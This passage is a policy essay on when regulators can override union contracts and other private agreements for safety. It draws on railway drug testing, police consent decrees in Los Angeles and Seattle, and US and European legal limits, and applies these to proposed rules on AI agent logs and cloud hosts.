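The unions lost the power to refuse the tests but kept a say over much of what surrounds them. The current Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Alcohol and Drug Use* divides the subject roughly like this:

| Matter | What the federal rule settles | What railways and unions can still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing a result | The employee can demand a prompt hearing | The deadline for the hearing, and later steps under the collective agreement |
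| Help with a drug or alcohol problem | Employees can refer themselves or a colleague for treatment and keep their jobs if they complete it | A different programme, if the union agrees in writing and the FRA approves |
| Confidentiality of treatment | The railway must keep referrals confidential | Exceptions, for example when somebody refuses the recommended treatment |

The referral programmes address the conspiracy of silence directly, because an employee who reports a colleague may now get him treated rather than fired. Arbitration also survived in a narrower form. The Department of Transportation explains that an arbitrator cannot overturn a medical reviewer's judgement of a test result but can cancel a test if the process was defective.

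The override does not cover tests that a railway adds on its own initiative. In February 1987 the freight railway Conrail announced that it would screen for drugs in its routine medical examinations. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court OKs Drug Tests of Rail Workers* reports that the company cited a collision between an Amtrak train and Conrail equipment at Chase, Maryland, a month earlier. Conrail won in the U.S. Supreme Court, in the 1989 decision on minor disputes, but only because its agreement with the unions arguably permitted the tests. A railway whose contract more clearly barred them might have had to bargain for years.

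### Police settlements in Los Angeles and Seattle

Federal police reform shows how contracts can conflict with a regulator's demands when there is no override. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue a city whose police repeatedly violate people's rights. Cities often settle, and a judge turns the settlement into an enforceable order called a consent decree. But the city's contract with its police union may contradict what the city promised in the settlement.

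In Los Angeles, the Justice Department investigated the police after a former officer, Rafael Perez, described corruption in an anti-gang unit. The city council approved a settlement before the department filed its lawsuit. The Police Protective League, which represented about 8,600 officers, argued that the settlement conflicted with its contract and asked to join the case, but the trial judge refused.

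The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. City of Los Angeles* (2002) reversed that refusal. The judges held that an employer cannot settle a claim about constitutional violations by changing a union contract without the union's consent. A court can change the contract only after finding the employer liable. The settlement promised to respect the League's bargaining rights, but it also let the city ask the federal judge to step in if bargaining took too long. That could have overridden the League's rights under California law without its consent.

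The League won the right to join the case and to appeal, but it could not veto the settlement. The trial judge had already approved the settlement, and the appeals court left it in force. The monitor had filed 21 quarterly reports by the end of 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. City of Los Angeles*, and federal oversight ended in 2013. The Justice Department could have sought a court order changing the contract, but it would first have had to win at trial.

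The union contract caused more trouble in Seattle. The city signed its settlement in July 2012, and by 2017 a monitor found that serious use of force had fallen by 60%, according to KUOW's *At long last Seattle police exit federal oversight*. Discipline was harder to reform. Cascade PBS's *Judge ends federal oversight of Seattle police after 13 years* (2025) describes an officer who punched a handcuffed woman in 2014 and fractured a bone near her eye. The department fired him, but he got his job back through the arbitration that the union contract required. A state appeals court overturned the reinstatement in 2021 because it violated the public policy against excessive force.

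In 2019 Judge James Robart ruled that a new police union contract had rolled back Seattle's accountability reforms and put the city partly out of compliance. He could keep the city under supervision, but the union had made no commitments to the court. Police tactics during the 2020 protests caused a further setback, so the contract explains only part of the delay.

Judge Robart released Seattle's police department from federal oversight on 3 September 2025, which the City of Seattle (2025) called a milestone. He was still worried about bargaining over discipline but had concluded that it was outside the court's authority, according to *Federal Oversight for Seattle Police Department Ends after 13 Years*. The Urbanist reports that at the final hearing he referred three times to the "neutering" of the accountability law and mentioned limits on police bargaining in Washington, D.C.

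Washington, D.C.'s city council removed police discipline from collective bargaining in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2022. The change applied only to future agreements, so the union had no valid claim that the council had broken an existing one. Overriding only future agreements is gentler, but the legislature has to wait for the old contract to expire.

The railway agency succeeded where the Justice Department struggled because it relied on a statute and a public rule. The Justice Department used consent decrees, which get much of their force from the parties' agreement, and the police unions had not agreed. An AI regulator that settled with the warehouse company over its missing logs would face the same problem if the union's contract banned the logs.

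### Limits in American law

An agency needs a statute that authorizes it to override contracts or give orders to third parties. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. In that case, a fisheries agency had made herring boats pay for the observers it put on board, although the statute did not mention such payments for those boats. A legislature can still give an agency wide discretion if it does so clearly.

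The railway agency could probably defend its testing rule even now, because its statute allowed "appropriate" rules for "all areas of railroad safety". The agency's current rule gives contractors the same responsibilities as railways, while the offshore drilling rules left contractors out of their definition of "You". An AI statute that authorised rules only for deployers would give an agency little basis for giving orders to a cloud host.

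Protection against searches limits how an agency can inspect third parties. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, though they can get one fairly easily. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule requiring hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because a hotel had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. An AI regulator could still demand logs from a host, but it should give the host a quick way to contest the demand. Searches of people are limited by how much evidence of danger the government has. EBSCO's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association* notes that in 1997 the Court rejected Georgia's drug tests for political candidates. Georgia could not point to anything like the railways' accident record.

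Free speech law protects some uses of data. Vermont restricted the sale and use of records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, mainly to stop drug companies from using them in sales pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three because it burdened particular speakers and messages while letting others use the same records. The majority suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions would have been easier to defend.

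The plan to restrict hazardous biological data would resemble Vermont's law if it kept virus sequences from AI developers but let everyone else use them freely. A law that set the same conditions for all users, based on the danger of the data, would have a better chance in court, though opponents could still argue that it restricts what scientists may publish. A duty to keep one's own logs is much less of a problem because it doesn't stop anyone from sharing information.

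Property and contract rights are weaker obstacles than they may appear. The Constitution bars states, but not Congress, from impairing contracts, and courts have long allowed exceptions for safety rules. In 1914, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a railway's charter could be a protected contract but still let the city of Goldsboro, North Carolina, restrict its trains. In 1921, the Court held that the expense to owners of private sidings did not invalidate an order to remove dangerous level crossings in New Jersey. Those owners were third parties, much like a retailer whose confidentiality clause is overridden by a logging law.

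The Court is stricter about physical entry. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. It also said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not count as takings. The government could therefore probably send its own inspectors into a data centre without owing compensation, but a law that let customers' private auditors enter whenever they liked might require it to pay the host.

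### Bargaining rights in Europe, and foreign hosts

Europe protects collective agreements more directly. *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008) arose after Turkish courts annulled an agreement between a union and a town council, and the workers had to pay back what they had gained from it. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to bargain collectively is an essential part of the freedom of association. A government can restrict that right only by law, for a legitimate aim and as far as is necessary in a democratic society.

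The supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, apply a similar test under a 1949 convention that the United States has not ratified. They accept interference with a signed agreement only as an exceptional measure, for a limited time and with protection for the workers.

A European legislature that wanted to override union contracts on AI logs would therefore need to explain why negotiation could not produce a workable log. It is less clear how far these rulings protect works council agreements, since works councils are not unions. Section 87 is likely to matter more in practice for German works councils.

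An override may also have no force abroad. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court enforced strictly in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). In 2016 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a cloud host, holding that Microsoft did not have to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over such data even when it is stored abroad. But a host with no American presence may ignore American law, and one with customers in several countries may face contradictory orders.

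The Federal Railroad Administration's *Control of Alcohol and Drug Use* proposed random tests for train crews who work in the United States but are based abroad. The current rule compromises by exempting these crews from random testing if they travel no more than ten miles into the United States from Canada or Mexico. For longer trips, the agency can recognise the foreign railway's testing programme as equivalent. An AI regulator could similarly accept logs that a foreign host keeps under its own country's rules.

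### The case against override

Workers often make concessions to win the terms that an override cancels. The Teamsters bargained for years with UPS over pay, hours and much else, and the ban on driver-facing cameras was part of the result. If a legislature voided that clause for safety reasons, UPS would recover its concession without returning whatever the drivers had given up for it. The current railway rule goes further and treats anyone who takes a regulated job as having consented to the tests. An engineer with twenty years' service and a mortgage might reasonably feel they had little choice but to consent.

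Overriding a private agreement can also deprive a regulator of information. People who think a measure is unfair stop telling managers what they know, as happened in Rule G's conspiracy of silence. The warehouse supervisors know best which of the agent's instructions are dangerous, and they may keep that to themselves if managers can use the log against them.

The hardest objection to answer is that employers can use "safety" as a pretext, for example to keep logs that also show who worked slowly. Drug traces can remain in urine for weeks, so a test justified by the danger of impaired drivers can also detect drug use on holiday. Lawrence Mann, a lawyer for the rail unions, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) that random tests would burden workers "without reasonable suspicion of anything". The unions' leaders did not dismiss safety, and James Kennedy of the Railway Labor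 Executives' Association said in the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Testing of Rail Workers in Mishaps Barred* that rail workers knew the need for it better than anyone. The FRA itself had found that managers' freedom to punish some offenders and excuse others had undermined support for Rule G.

### Safeguards for the people overridden

Limits on disciplinary use most directly address the fear that employers will use safety as a pretext for disciplining workers. These limits do little harm to a measure that works by providing information, but much more to one that works by deterrence. Drug tests deter drug use because a positive result removes an employee from safety-sensitive work, so a ban on consequences would remove the deterrent. The FRA made the same point about locomotive cameras. An AI log is mainly for reconstructing what the agent did, so a law could bar its use in pay, dismissal and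 performance reviews without losing much. The law would need an exception for sabotage, and perhaps one that allowed retraining for a supervisor who never questions the agent.

In the United States, such limits can also keep a court from striking down the rule. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a hospital's drug tests of pregnant patients because staff passed the results to the police.

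An expiry date forces an agency to justify an override again once it has evidence. But the credit union regulator's power to examine suppliers expired, and Congress has not restored it in 25 years. The railway rule is more flexible because it adjusts the requirement instead of ending it. Each year, railways must give random drug tests to the equivalent of half their employees in regulated jobs. If fewer than 1% of the tests are positive for two years running, the Federal Railroad Administration may cut the rate to 25%. For a workforce of 100,000, that would reduce the number of tests from 50,000 a year to 25,000. A single year at 1% or above brings the higher rate back. Similarly, an AI regulator could require a full log at first and accept samples once its audits found few problems.

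Consultation takes time, but skipping it may take longer. The FRA held several days of hearings and invited comments at two stages before it issued its rule. The unions sued anyway, but the agency then had two years of evidence to show the judges. In Los Angeles, the city and the Justice Department argued that letting the union join the case would slow reform. The Ninth Circuit said this was no reason to marginalise people with some of the strongest interests in the outcome.

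Consultation gives workers no power over the result, but under the railways' alternative treatment programmes a union and a railway can replace the government's version with their own if it meets the same objectives. A law on AI logs could copy this by requiring records good enough to reconstruct each decision and letting a union or works council agree a different method with the employer, subject to the regulator's approval. They might replace names with codes and let a neutral person hold the key. The default version would still have to protect staff who have no union or works council to negotiate for them.
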